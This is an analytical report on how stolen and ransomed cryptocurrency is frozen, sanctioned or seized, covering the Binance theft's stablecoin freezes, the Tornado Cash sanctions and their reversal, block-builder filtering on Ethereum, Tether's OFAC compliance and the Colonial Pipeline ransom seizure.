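The published totals differ mainly because people counted at different times. Elliptic, in the last row, is another company that traces cryptocurrency.

| Who counted | When | Stolen | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether and Circle combined | 29 October | | $2.38bn |
| Binance | 29 October, 23:35 UTC | | $2.54bn |
| TRM Labs | 30 October, 00:30 UTC | $6.36bn | $2.7bn |
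| Chainalysis | 30 October | $6.4bn | $2.8bn |
| Binance | By 31 October | $6.3bn | About $3bn |
| Binance | 3 November | $6.34bn | $2.85bn |
| Elliptic | By 3 November | $6.43bn | $2.85bn |

The estimates of the loss are within about 2% of each other. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) gives an earlier, lower Chainalysis estimate of $5.912 billion at the time of the theft. Chainalysis probably raised its estimate because it found more stolen transfers, since cryptocurrency prices fell the next day and a new valuation alone would have lowered the figure. Elliptic's slightly higher total covers 11 blockchains, compared with TRM's ten.

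The first figure for frozen money, $2.38 billion, comes from Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). It combines nearly $1.57 billion frozen by Tether with more than $800 million frozen by Circle. A few hours later, TRM reported that Tether had frozen $1.77 billion, and that Ripple, World Liberty Financial and Arbitrum had together frozen almost $100 million more.

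Binance then lowered its own total from about $3 billion to $2.85 billion. On the night of the theft, its co-founder Yi He said Ripple had frozen roughly $200 million, about $160 million more than TRM found. If Binance's higher total included that claim, correcting it would explain the drop almost exactly. This is a guess, and "about $3 billion" is too imprecise to test it.

The figures for Circle are harder to reconcile. Circle announced about $825 million that night, but in late November Weeks and Kharif put its freezes at $1.1 billion. Added to TRM's figure for Tether, that makes $2.87 billion, which is more than the $2.85 billion that Binance and Elliptic give for all freezes combined. The $1.1 billion must therefore include other funds, perhaps USDC that Circle froze in Binance's own wallets as a precaution. The lower figure matches the ledger better. According to Donnelly, the thieves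 took 780 million USDC and then another 43 million, which adds up to the 823 million that Circle froze at 21:04.

None of these totals is an amount recovered, although the crypto research regulation lab says in its summary that the freezes "recovered" $2.8 billion. Binance covered its customers' losses from its own reserves. By 31 October it had replaced about 90% of the affected amount and was still buying the rest, which consisted of less common tokens.

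### What the freezes caught

The next table combines TRM's count of the frozen money with the amounts that Novaknown reports as having escaped.

| Coin | Frozen | Not frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | $825m | None reported | Close to 100% |
| USD1 | $28m | None reported | Close to 100% |
| USDT | $1.77bn | $685m | 72% |
| RLUSD | $40.5m | $48m | 46% |
| Bitcoin and ether | About $20m | $2.4bn | Under 1% |
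| XRP | None | $296m | 0% |

Nobody froze any of the 18,270 bitcoin or any of the ether on Ethereum's main chain. The $20 million in the table is 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, which the Security Council moved out of the thieves' address with a power it had first used after the KelpDAO theft in April. The council also took some of Arbitrum's own token. It acted a little over three and a half hours after the theft on its network, compared with between two and three days in April, presumably because it already had a working procedure.

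A company's ability to freeze stolen cryptocurrency depends on the coin. Ripple froze its stablecoin, RLUSD, but could not freeze XRP, the native coin it is best known for. The thieves took the XRP in the first four minutes, and it was still in one of their addresses two days later. Ripple froze RLUSD an hour after Tether's first freeze, when the thieves had already sold more than half of what they took.

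The $685 million in USDT escaped freezing in three ways. The thieves sold $325 million for about 122,300 ether, put about $300 million into JustLend, a lending service on Tron, and deposited $60 million at Aave, another lending service, as security for a loan of 19,760 ether. The sale and the loan supplied about a third of the 420,000 ether that the thieves held the next day, so some of the money appears in the table twice, as escaped USDT and as ether. A lending service pools its customers' coins, so Tether could not have frozen the thieves' deposits without also blocking other people's money, as it had when it froze THORChain's vaults earlier that month.

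The race model from the first section partly fits this case. The thieves held about $3.4 billion in stablecoins at one time or another, and sold $325 million of it in about 20 minutes, or $16 million a minute. The model predicts that a freeze at that point would catch $3.07 billion. Issuers froze only $2.66 billion, because the thieves used several ways out and the model allows for only one. The $408 million difference consists of the two deposits at lending services and the RLUSD sales.

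At $16 million a minute, the thieves would have needed about three and a half hours to sell all their stablecoins, and 51 minutes to sell the USDC alone. A six-hour delay, like the one in the Drift case, could have cost Binance all the stablecoins that the issuers froze. A freeze 20 minutes earlier would have saved at most another $325 million from being sold, about 5% of the theft.

### Why the thieves still held stablecoins

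Chainalysis describes the thieves as rushing. They moved $500 million in stablecoins to an address used only for swapping and sold $325 million of it. Ten minutes later they sent the other $175 million to new addresses, where issuers froze it. But when Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the theft, the money was still in the address that had first received it.

One reason is that the thieves took all 64 coins and tokens in Binance's largest Ethereum wallet in one transaction, without choosing among them. The mix reflected what Binance's customers usually withdraw, including a lot of dollar tokens. At Bitget and Drift, the thieves had time to convert what they stole into the coins they preferred.

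Selling also cost the thieves about 12%, since they received ether worth about $285 million for their $325 million. At that rate, selling all $3.4 billion would have cost them about $400 million, and selling faster would probably have cost more. They did worse on the loan from Aave, which gave them ether worth about $46 million for $60 million in USDT. Novaknown cites a Bitquery analysis that puts the thieves' total loss from bad prices at about $119 million. Half of that went to traders and bots that profit from price differences, and most of the rest went to the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks and the people who supply coins for trading.

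Chainalysis also believes that the freezes came sooner than the thieves expected. As far as the published accounts show, they sold the USDT first and never touched the USDC. They may have thought the USDC could wait, because Circle had said in April that it froze funds only when legally compelled. But they had also stolen the USDC later, so they had less time to sell it, and the ledger cannot show which reason mattered more.

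Novaknown argues that defenders caught more in this case than at Bybit, where they caught less than 4%, because a large share of the coins had an issuer, not because of the response. The comparison with Bybit is fair, but the Drift case showed that an issuer also has to act. Thieves will now expect a freeze within about half an hour of the alarm, so issuers may find it hard to catch as large a share again.

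### Where the rest of the money went

About $3.5 billion had still not been frozen or recovered. On 31 October the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked cryptocurrency services to block them. The same day, EconoTimes reported that the thieves were swapping TRX, Tron's native coin, for stablecoins and depositing those with decentralised services. The swaps put some of the money back into coins that an issuer can freeze, at least until it entered a shared pool.

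The number of addresses grew quickly. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic had traced the money through 12,000 addresses and more than 40,000 transactions by 3 November. Three weeks later, the Korean news report *바이낸스, 동결명령 전에 63억 4,000만 달러 먼저 투입…엔지니어 노트북이 뚫렸다* (채, 2026) put the number of addresses on a court's list at about 26,000.

Chainalysis attributed the volume of transfers to automation and noticed that the thieves often sent money back to addresses they had used before. These transfers give investigators more to sort through but don't bring the thieves closer to cashing out. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions, and an ordinary program could produce thousands of transfers.

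The list of 26,000 addresses was part of the worldwide freezing order that a court in Abu Dhabi issued on 18 November. The order covers up to $6.5 billion, which is a ceiling, not the amount frozen or recovered. It matters for the bitcoin and ether mainly if they later reach an exchange or broker bound by the order.

By late November the thieves had started using services that make the money harder to follow. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report of 27 November, cites estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain. Elliptic warned that the total may count some money more than once. Elliptic also traced $342 million into coinjoins.

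The two amounts may also overlap, since thieves can use THORChain to turn ether into bitcoin and then put the bitcoin through a coinjoin. Depending on the overlap, between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion of the unfrozen money had gone through neither service, or more if the THORChain figure counts some money more than once. The thieves had moved much of their money between their own addresses, so not all of this remainder was idle.

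The day after the theft, The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) quoted Bernardo Brites, who runs a stablecoin payments company, as saying that thieves can typically launder such money only in the first few hours, before other businesses blacklist it. That may be true of exchanges that check their deposits, but it was not true of THORChain or the coinjoins, where researchers saw activity increase four weeks after the theft. Ari Redbord of TRM expects the laundering to take months or even years. Coinjoins do not produce cash, so the thieves still have to find a broker to buy the coins, and the police or the court order may be able to reach that broker.

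### Services that declined to block

THORChain's website says that it does not "censor" transactions or check its users' identities, and presents this as a matter of financial freedom. On 26 November its co-founder Chad Barraford argued that 98% of trading on THORChain served people's financial freedom, and that if it closed, criminals would find another place to swap their coins.

Neither argument fully addresses the FBI's request, which was for services to block listed addresses, not to shut down. Blocking those addresses would not affect the other 98% of trading. Barraford is probably right that the thieves would go elsewhere, but their 12% loss on the night of the theft suggests that moving $600 million through smaller services could cost them much more.

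A stronger argument for THORChain is that no single party should be able to decide whose money moves. Many independent operators run the network, so no one company can carry out the FBI's request. But the network can halt trading, and had stopped all swaps involving Tron on 9 October, after Tether froze THORChain's vaults. Halting everyone's swaps is much cruder than refusing one address, and operators who began to refuse addresses could expect requests from other governments too. The operators also have a financial interest in continuing. TRM estimates that the thieves' swaps brought in as much as $1 million in fees.

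Redbord called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service in this way. The appeal does not seem to have stopped the flow, though the total might have been higher without it.

Elliptic says that a person using the name Kruw coordinates most of the coinjoins the thieves used. Reuters could not reach Kruw, so Kruw's reasons for not blocking the coins are unknown. A coordinator of this kind brings participants together but normally never holds their keys, so it could refuse coins from a listed address but could not freeze them.

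Critics have also questioned the conduct of the professional traders who bought the $325 million in USDT. TRM argues that checking addresses in real time could have alerted them that the coins were stolen, and crypto research regulation lab asks whether they had a legal duty to refuse. The traders had little information, because they bought before Binance had announced anything and well before the FBI published its list. But an unknown address that sells $325 million at a 12% loss in 20 minutes is suspicious in itself. Bitquery found that the traders kept only about $6.7 million and passed most of their margin on to others.

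Aave froze the affected markets after the thieves had taken out their loan, and the exchange Coinbase blocked transactions with the compromised wallets.

### The debate over issuers' power

Before October, Circle mainly defended its slow freezes by saying that it should wait for a legal authority. The Binance case shows how little time an authority may need, though it doesn't refute Circle's position. No court could have considered the matter in the 26 minutes between Monahan's warning to Tether and Circle's freeze. Circle said it had acted in coordination with law enforcement, which is consistent with its policy if an agency directed it to freeze the money, but means the policy had changed if a request was enough.

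The people suing Circle over the Drift attack can now point out how quickly it can act. Circle can reply that the government asked for its help this time, provided no agency asked during the Drift attack.

Weeks and Kharif call both companies' speed unusual and see it as a sign of how serious the hack was. A victim with less money or fewer contacts in Washington cannot count on an equally fast response. The next theft of about $10 million will be a better test of whether the issuers have changed their practice.

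It is also unclear who decided to freeze the funds. In *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, Sinkewicz (2026) credits federal authorities with freezing more than $2.7 billion, but only the issuers and Arbitrum's council could carry out those freezes. This matters most to someone whose money an issuer has frozen by mistake, because if an agency made only an informal request, there may be no order to challenge.

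Crypto research regulation lab raises a related concern about World Liberty Financial, which has links to President Trump's family. Few people would object if it froze coins stolen from Binance, but the same power would let a company close to a sitting president block a political opponent's money. Its critics could not easily tell a legitimate freeze from a political one.

The total value of stablecoins in circulation fell the day after the hack. Other cryptocurrencies fell as well, so people were probably reacting to the theft more than to the issuers' power to freeze coins.

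## Before-and-after evidence on sanctions

In the Binance case, issuers froze the thieves' addresses within about an hour of the theft. Sanctions usually work more slowly and less directly. The best-documented example is Tornado Cash, a mixer that the US Treasury put on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022. Companies froze hardly any money as a result, but most of the mixer's users left. Because the ledger records every deposit and withdrawal, researchers could compare the mixer's use before and after its listing, and before and after the Treasury removed it from the list in March 2025.

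### Who has to obey a designation

The designation of Tornado Cash required US persons, including companies, to block and report any Tornado Cash property they held and to stop dealing with the mixer unless they had a licence, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). Most of these duties do not apply to people abroad, but a foreign bank that knowingly provides significant services to a listed party may lose its access to American banks.

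A designation changes nothing on the blockchain itself. Since 2018, OFAC has included cryptocurrency addresses in its list where it knows them, according to *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024), but Ethereum's software does not check transfers against the list, so somebody has to add a check and decide to use it. A designation therefore depends on people who fear US law, or who fear losing business with companies that do. The Treasury gave thefts by North Korean hackers as a main reason for the designation, but those hackers have little reason to fear either.

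The Treasury said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019. The three thefts it named account for about $559 million, or 8% of that, including $455 million from the Ronin bridge. The Treasury did not itemise the rest in its announcement. If much of it was lawful, the users most likely to leave because of the designation were those whose lawful transactions helped to hide criminal ones.

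### Why nobody could switch off the pools

Tornado Cash consists of pools that each accept one fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether. A depositor keeps a secret code and can later use it to prove to the pool's smart contract that one withdrawal is due, without revealing which deposit it came from. The contract then sends the same amount to another address.

The privacy this gives depends on how many other deposits are in the pool. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an example. If a pool contains only one deposit, everyone knows whose money is withdrawn next. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly.

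Many other mixers are businesses that hold their customers' coins, so police can arrest the operators and seize the money. Tornado Cash keeps the coins in smart contracts, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the pools. After that, not even the developers could block a user or close a pool. Some of the mixer's other contracts could still be changed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's summary of the later court case. Tornado Cash's website was an ordinary one that its host could take down.

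### Circle and Tether

Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses the same day, but this caught only about $75,000. Tether declined to act without a request from the authorities. It began freezing addresses on OFAC's list on its own initiative 16 months later, in December 2023.

Neither company could freeze the ether. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) report in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* that the pools held more than 200,000 ether before the designation, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The issuers' response times differed by more than a year, but this had almost no effect on how much of the mixer's money was frozen.

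### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues treat the sanctions designation of Tornado Cash as a natural experiment. They collected the transactions of its ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023, covering about 135 weeks before the announcement and 73 weeks after. Transactions fell by 72%.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
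| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The announcement seems to have come as a surprise. The total value of TORN, a token whose holders vote on how to run Tornado Cash, reached a local peak of $40 million the day before and then fell by 60% within days. The token fell less, by 40%, when an attacker took control of the voting system in May 2023.

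The drop in use was too sudden to be a general market trend, but other events that week could have contributed to it. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the designation was announced. The main website also went offline and some exchanges began blocking the listed addresses, though these were probably responses to the designation.

Part of the New York Fed analysis uses difference-in-differences, which normally compares a group affected by an event with an unaffected group. All four pools were on the sanctions list, so there was no unaffected group, and the results only show how much use fell in each pool. The standard errors are practically zero, but they mostly reflect applying the method to four pools rather than the precision of the estimates.

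Cristodaro and colleagues added two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and extended the data to 19 June 2025. They report that use fell by more than 90% on all three blockchains within a month. They acknowledge that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison and could not see whether users had switched to off-chain swaps or private bridges.

A 90% fall is probably too high an estimate for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the designation, but their table lists only 201,751 ether deposits from launch to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, the pools would have reached that total in about a year. The New York Fed's average of 1,184 fits the total much better and implies about 250 a week after 2023. The lasting fall on Ethereum was therefore closer to three quarters.

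The declines on the other two blockchains, which have weaker ties to US companies, indicate that the designation affected many people it did not legally bind. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that these declines occurred because many users moved their money through Ethereum before mixing it, and because the same wallet software applied the same checks on all three blockchains.

### How much money stayed in the pools

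Withdrawals fell almost as much as deposits, so the pools could keep most of their money even with much less traffic. Brownworth and colleagues report that many people withdrew at first, but the pools then gradually refilled. Three of the four pools held more on average after the designation than before it, and they conclude that the mixer remained viable.

That comparison favors the mixer because the "before" average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were still filling up. After the designation, people made about 34 more withdrawals than deposits a week, according to the same report. At that rate, the pools would have lost about 2,500 deposits over 73 weeks, or a fifth of those they held in August 2022. The fourth pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether and contains most of the money, held less on average after the designation than before.

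Cristodaro and colleagues, by contrast, overstate the decline. They write that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and that balances kept falling after the delisting. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so the pools' balances can be worked out from their table of deposits and withdrawals. In June 2025 the pools still held about 148,000 ether, roughly a quarter less than the 200,000 they started with.

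Traffic fell by about three quarters, but the money in the pools fell by much less. The remaining pools still held enough deposits to hide a small sum reasonably well, but a large theft would stand out more. Putting 50,000 ether into the 100-ether pool takes 500 deposits, and in June 2025 the pool contained only 1,294, so the thief's own deposits would have made up more than a quarter of the new total. Some of the other deposits may belong to people who have lost their codes or are afraid to withdraw. Those deposits provide little cover, because an observer who sees a withdrawal can largely rule them out.

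Cristodaro and colleagues point out that the designation also stranded honest owners' money. They suggest that blocking specific addresses would do less harm than sanctioning a whole service.

### Sanctioned transactions had to wait

An Ethereum payment takes effect only when a block includes it, so the people who assemble blocks could have shut the pools in practice by refusing every transaction that used them. Since September 2022, most blocks have come from specialised builders. A builder sends its block to a relay, which offers it to the proposer, the operator whose turn it is to add a block. Builders and relays can filter out sanctioned transactions. A proposer cannot see a block's contents before accepting it, but can choose to accept blocks only from those that filter.

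Brownworth and colleagues describe *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), by Anton Wahrstätter and co-authors, as the study closest to their own. It measured how long Tornado Cash transactions waited to enter a block. The average wait rose by 85%, from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to about 29 seconds that November. Wahrstätter's team also estimated that parties intending to comply with the sanctions made 46% of Ethereum's blocks.

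The two figures fit together well. Suppose a share *p* of builders refuse a transaction, and which builder makes the next block is a matter of chance. On average, the transaction then enters block number

1/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 46%, the average wait is 1.85 blocks instead of one, an increase of 85%. The exact match may be partly luck, because waiting times also depend on the fees people offer. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which gives the following averages.

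| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average blocks until inclusion | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 46% | 1.9 | 22 seconds |
| 89% | 9.1 | just under 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |

Only a unanimous refusal would stop the transaction permanently. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), which proposes holding builders accountable for the transactions they leave out, therefore uses "censorship" to mean a longer wait, not permanent exclusion.

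In August 2023, Ethereum came close to the situation in the table's third row. On 17 August, a federal court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, according to Brownworth and colleagues. Titan Builder, a company that made only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, then included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders handled.

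Even so, most of the transactions got through. The New York Fed estimates imply that about 1.4% of blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction just before the ruling. The share then fell by 0.18 percentage points, a drop barely distinguishable from chance. Without Titan and a smaller company, Faith Builder, the share would have fallen by about two thirds. Brownworth and colleagues see this dependence on one company as a weakness in Ethereum's resistance to censorship. They are right, but another builder could have taken Titan's place if it had also refused, because anyone can become one.

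Brownworth and colleagues think that the ruling changed the builders' minds by clarifying the law. But six days later, on 23 August, US prosecutors announced criminal charges against two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. The charges might well have alarmed builders more than a civil judgment did. The study uses weekly data, and the builders stopped towards the end of the month, so it cannot separate the effects of the two events.

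The study is also weak evidence of why some builders and proposers kept including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues infer a philosophical motive because blocks with these transactions paid up to 23% less in priority fees. But a builder who never filters anything doesn't need a philosophical reason to include a transaction. The study also compares different blocks, so it doesn't show how much a builder earns by adding one more transaction to the same block.

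*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay in the study had let some sanctioned transactions through, including those that claimed to comply, and that the largest gaps followed changes to OFAC's list. OFAC added new Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and the paper reports that the relay run by Flashbots updated its own list two days later. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on how builders profit from ordering transactions, found that Flashbots was the only relay to have complied fully until that November update.

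The two days are a rare direct measurement of the time between a listing and its enforcement. This delay is much longer than the extra 13 seconds that transactions waited on average once filtering was in place.

### The designation is overturned

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury a month after the designation. They lost in August 2023 but won on appeal on 26 November 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), better known as *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended on the meaning of "property". The sanctions law allows the government to block property, and the users argued that the unchangeable contracts were not property.

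Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), another law firm's account, explains the court's reasoning. Property is something a person can own, control and keep others from using, and nobody could do that with these contracts. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which also makes sales automatically, but the appeal judges rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

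The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash was narrower than the title of Levin, McDonald and colleagues' *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* suggests. The users had sued only over the contracts that nobody could change. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the court did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organisation. The judgment therefore gives little protection to a mixer whose operators can still change its code or hold its customers' coins.

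The Treasury did not appeal. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the lower court that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and that there was nothing left to decide. Its public explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), referred to "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on new technology. The users replied that the Treasury could not avoid a judgment this way. In April the court agreed and barred the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

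The developers still faced sanctions and prosecution after the reversal. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement from a group that lobbies for decentralised finance, notes that Semenov stayed on the sanctions list. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges, of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Such prosecutions may deter others from building mixers, but the existing pools work without their developers.

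### Did the delisting bring thieves back?

Global Ledger reports that thieves used Tornado Cash in 41.57% of the hacks in 2025. It also reports that Tornado Cash's share of all mixer use rose from 42.9% in the first half of the year to 74.3% in the second, and attributes the increase to the mixer's removal from the sanctions list.

The figures are inconsistent. Global Ledger counts 60 hacks that involved a mixer in the first half of the year and 55 in the second. Applying the two shares to those counts gives about 67 hacks that involved Tornado Cash, or 26% of the year's total. But 41.57% of 255 hacks is 106, and the survey's text gives 115, which is its count for all mixers together.

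Tornado Cash use may not have increased. The first-half figure of 42.9% matches 51 of that period's 119 hacks. If Global Ledger calculated it that way, the other 55 of the 106 hacks involving Tornado Cash were in the second half, about 40% of that period's 136 hacks. Thieves would then have used Tornado Cash in a similar share of hacks in both halves, and Global Ledger would have compared a share of all hacks with a share of some smaller group. This is a guess, and it does not explain the 74.3% figure.

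Even if the increase was real, the delisting may not have caused it. The first half of the year includes more than three months after 21 March, so it is a poor measure of use under sanctions. Tornado Cash's share could also have risen because thieves had fewer alternatives after eXch closed in April, although eXch was not strictly a mixer. The share also depends on which coins were stolen, since thieves with ether have more use for an Ethereum mixer than thieves with bitcoin. Hackers who already ignored US law could have used the pools while the sanctions were in force.

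Global Ledger's figures on exchanges are better evidence that the delisting mattered. Before it, exchanges received $278,000 directly from Tornado Cash in 2025, or 0.16% of what left the mixer. Afterwards they received $66.7 million, or 4.74%, though more than 95% of the money still went somewhere else first. A delisting should affect exchanges most, because many of them had to obey the sanctions or chose to.

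The same percentages imply that about $2.2 million a day left the mixer before the delisting and $4.9 million a day afterwards, though changes in ether's price could explain some of the increase. Over the whole year, people deposited $2.05 billion on Ethereum and withdrew $1.57 billion, a net inflow of about $480 million. Global Ledger traced roughly a third of the deposits to hacks, scams and other high-risk sources. The rest suggests that lawful users also returned, though it may include some criminal money that Global Ledger could not identify.

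Cristodaro and colleagues report a limited recovery after the delisting in their summary, but none in the body of the paper. Their data end only three months after it and mostly count transactions, so they would miss a few large deposits or a recovery later in the year.

### Services with an operator

Most designated services, unlike Tornado Cash, have an operator. OFAC listed one such mixer, Blender, on 6 May 2022, three months before Tornado Cash.

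Blender closed that year, but a very similar mixer called Sinbad opened within months. OFAC designated Sinbad on 29 November 2023, almost 19 months after it designated Blender, and police in several countries seized Sinbad's website at the same time. In January 2025 US prosecutors charged three Russians with running both mixers. The sanctions on Blender helped to shut it down, but apparently did not stop its operators from starting another mixer.

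Garantex, a Russian exchange, kept operating under its own name for 35 months after OFAC designated it in April 2022. US prosecutors later said that it had changed its working addresses every day, so an exchange that checked deposits against a fixed list would not have recognised them. In March 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million of USDT in its wallets. A successor, Grinex, soon took over its customers. OFAC designated Grinex that August, about five months after the seizures.

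| Service | Designated | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Garantex | April 2022 | Stayed open until the seizures of March 2025, then Grinex replaced it |
| Blender | May 2022 | Closed in 2022, then Sinbad replaced it |
| Tornado Cash | August 2022 | Pools stayed open, but traffic fell by about three quarters |
| Sinbad | November 2023 | Police seized its website at the same time |

Tornado Cash, which nobody could shut down, lost most of its traffic almost immediately after it was sanctioned, while Garantex, a company, kept operating for nearly three years. Their customers probably explain much of the difference. Many Tornado Cash users needed American exchanges or worried about US law. Garantex served mainly Russians, many of whom had already lost access to Western banks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

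Closing a company has a more immediate effect than sanctioning it, because customers can no longer use it and the authorities may be able to seize its money. But the owners can take their customer list to a new company. A mixer's users are harder to move, because although anyone can copy Tornado Cash's code, the copy starts with empty pools and provides almost no privacy until other people join.

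### Checking Tether's freezes against OFAC's list

By 2026 Tether had a much better record of acting on sanctions designations than in 2022. It had frozen every USDT address on OFAC's list that Bitquery checked, 80 on Ethereum and 100 on Tron. Another 231 frozen addresses carry a sanctions label from an analytics company but are not on the list. Bitquery rightly left these out, because the labels are only inferences about who controls an address.

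The perfect score may overstate Tether's compliance. Bitquery describes the 180 addresses both as all the relevant addresses on OFAC's list and as a subset of the addresses Tether has frozen. If it started with the frozen addresses and looked for them on the list, the score could only be 100%. The check also used the list from August 2026, after OFAC had removed Tornado Cash, so the score does not reflect Tether's refusal to freeze Tornado Cash addresses in 2022.

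The score also leaves out how long Tether took. Bitquery tried to measure the delay but abandoned the attempt, which gave a median of 2,773 days, or more than seven and a half years. For some addresses the result was 16 years, longer than their blockchain had existed.

These calculated delays are far longer than the actual ones because they are counted from the original designation, the only date available. Suppose OFAC listed a terrorist group in 2010, found one of its addresses in 2025 and added the address to the existing entry. If Tether froze the address the next day, the calculated delay would be 15 years instead of one day.

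Comparing old versions of the list would show when each address first appeared. Researchers used a similar method to measure Flashbots' two-day delay in November 2022. Some delays would probably be negative, because Tether can freeze an address at police request before OFAC lists it. A short median delay could therefore reflect early police requests as much as quick responses to OFAC, so the two kinds of freeze would need to be counted separately.

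## Ransomware payments and their recovery

Most ransomware victims pay in bitcoin, which Tether cannot freeze. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some no longer encrypt them at all.

### How a ransom differs from a theft

Someone who pays a ransom knows the amount, the time and the receiving address before the money moves, so there need not be any delay in detection, whereas the Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days. The police could already be watching the address when the payment arrives.

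Many victims would rather keep an attack secret, and the police are unlikely to look for money that its owner never reported. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a report by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, describes leaked chats from inside one gang. The chats exposed several victims who had paid to keep an incident from becoming public.

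Gangs also had a reason to avoid payment systems that a company controls. *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (Huang, Aliapoulios et al., 2018) describes how early gangs took prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Paysafecard. The law could compel the companies behind the vouchers to reverse a payment or trace the recipient, and the major gangs moved to bitcoin. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that bitcoin still dominated ransomware while stablecoins were growing elsewhere, and noted that stablecoins can be a poor tool for criminals because issuers can freeze them. The threat of a freeze may therefore have steered gangs away from coins with an issuer. But bitcoin is also easy for a panicking victim to buy, and that alone could explain why gangs ask for it.

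A quick freeze can hurt the victim. Huang and colleagues found a way to divert victims from the Cerber gang's payment site but decided not to use it, because those victims would have lost their chance to get their files back. Cerber also doubled its price five days after a victim first opened the payment page. Ideally, the police would stop the money just after the victim receives the decryption key. There is no such point for a victim who pays to keep stolen files from being published, since the gang can publish them at any time.

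### Colonial Pipeline

The best-known seizure of a ransom followed an attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, in 2021. According to Courthouse News, the attackers got into its network through a remote-access account on 29 April, and an employee found the ransom note about a week later. Colonial shut down part of its infrastructure, which led to a petrol shortage. On 8 May it paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million.

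The software came from DarkSide, a group that ran ransomware as a service. In this arrangement, developers license malware to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with the developers.

According to the FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the seizure warrant, Colonial told the FBI on 8 May which address it had paid, as *Feds seize $2.3M in cryptocurrency wallet* reports. Agents then followed the coins through several transfers on the public ledger until 63.7 bitcoin reached an address whose secret key the FBI held. A judge in northern California authorised the seizure on 7 June, 30 days after the payment, and the US Department of Justice announced it the same day in *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*.

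The FBI did not explain how it had obtained the key. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security (2021) that agents had most likely taken the money from the affiliate who got DarkSide into Colonial's systems. The amount seized is consistent with this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites the tracing company Elliptic, which estimated the affiliate's share at 85%, or 63.75 of the 75 bitcoin paid. Motherboard noticed that the warrant placed the property in northern California, which suggests that agents may have got the key by serving a warrant on a company there. Both explanations could be right if the affiliate had left the key on that company's computers.

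The FBI did not seize DarkSide's own 15% of the ransom, about 11 bitcoin. It seized the other 85%, but those coins were worth only $2.3 million by then, or 52% of the ransom's original dollar value. The fall in the price of bitcoin, from about $58,700 to $36,100, accounts for about $1.4 million of the $2.1 million difference, and the missing coins account for the other $0.7 million. The number of coins is the fairer measure of what the FBI achieved, because price changes can raise or lower the dollar value. The Justice Department had announced only a seizure, so Colonial still had to get the money back.

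Nobody froze the coins during those 30 days, and they kept moving. The FBI recovered 63.7 bitcoin because they ended up at an address whose private key it had. If they stayed there, agents could have seized them a week earlier or a week later. If the gang had moved them to an address whose key the FBI did not have, the gang would have kept them however quickly the judge signed the warrant.

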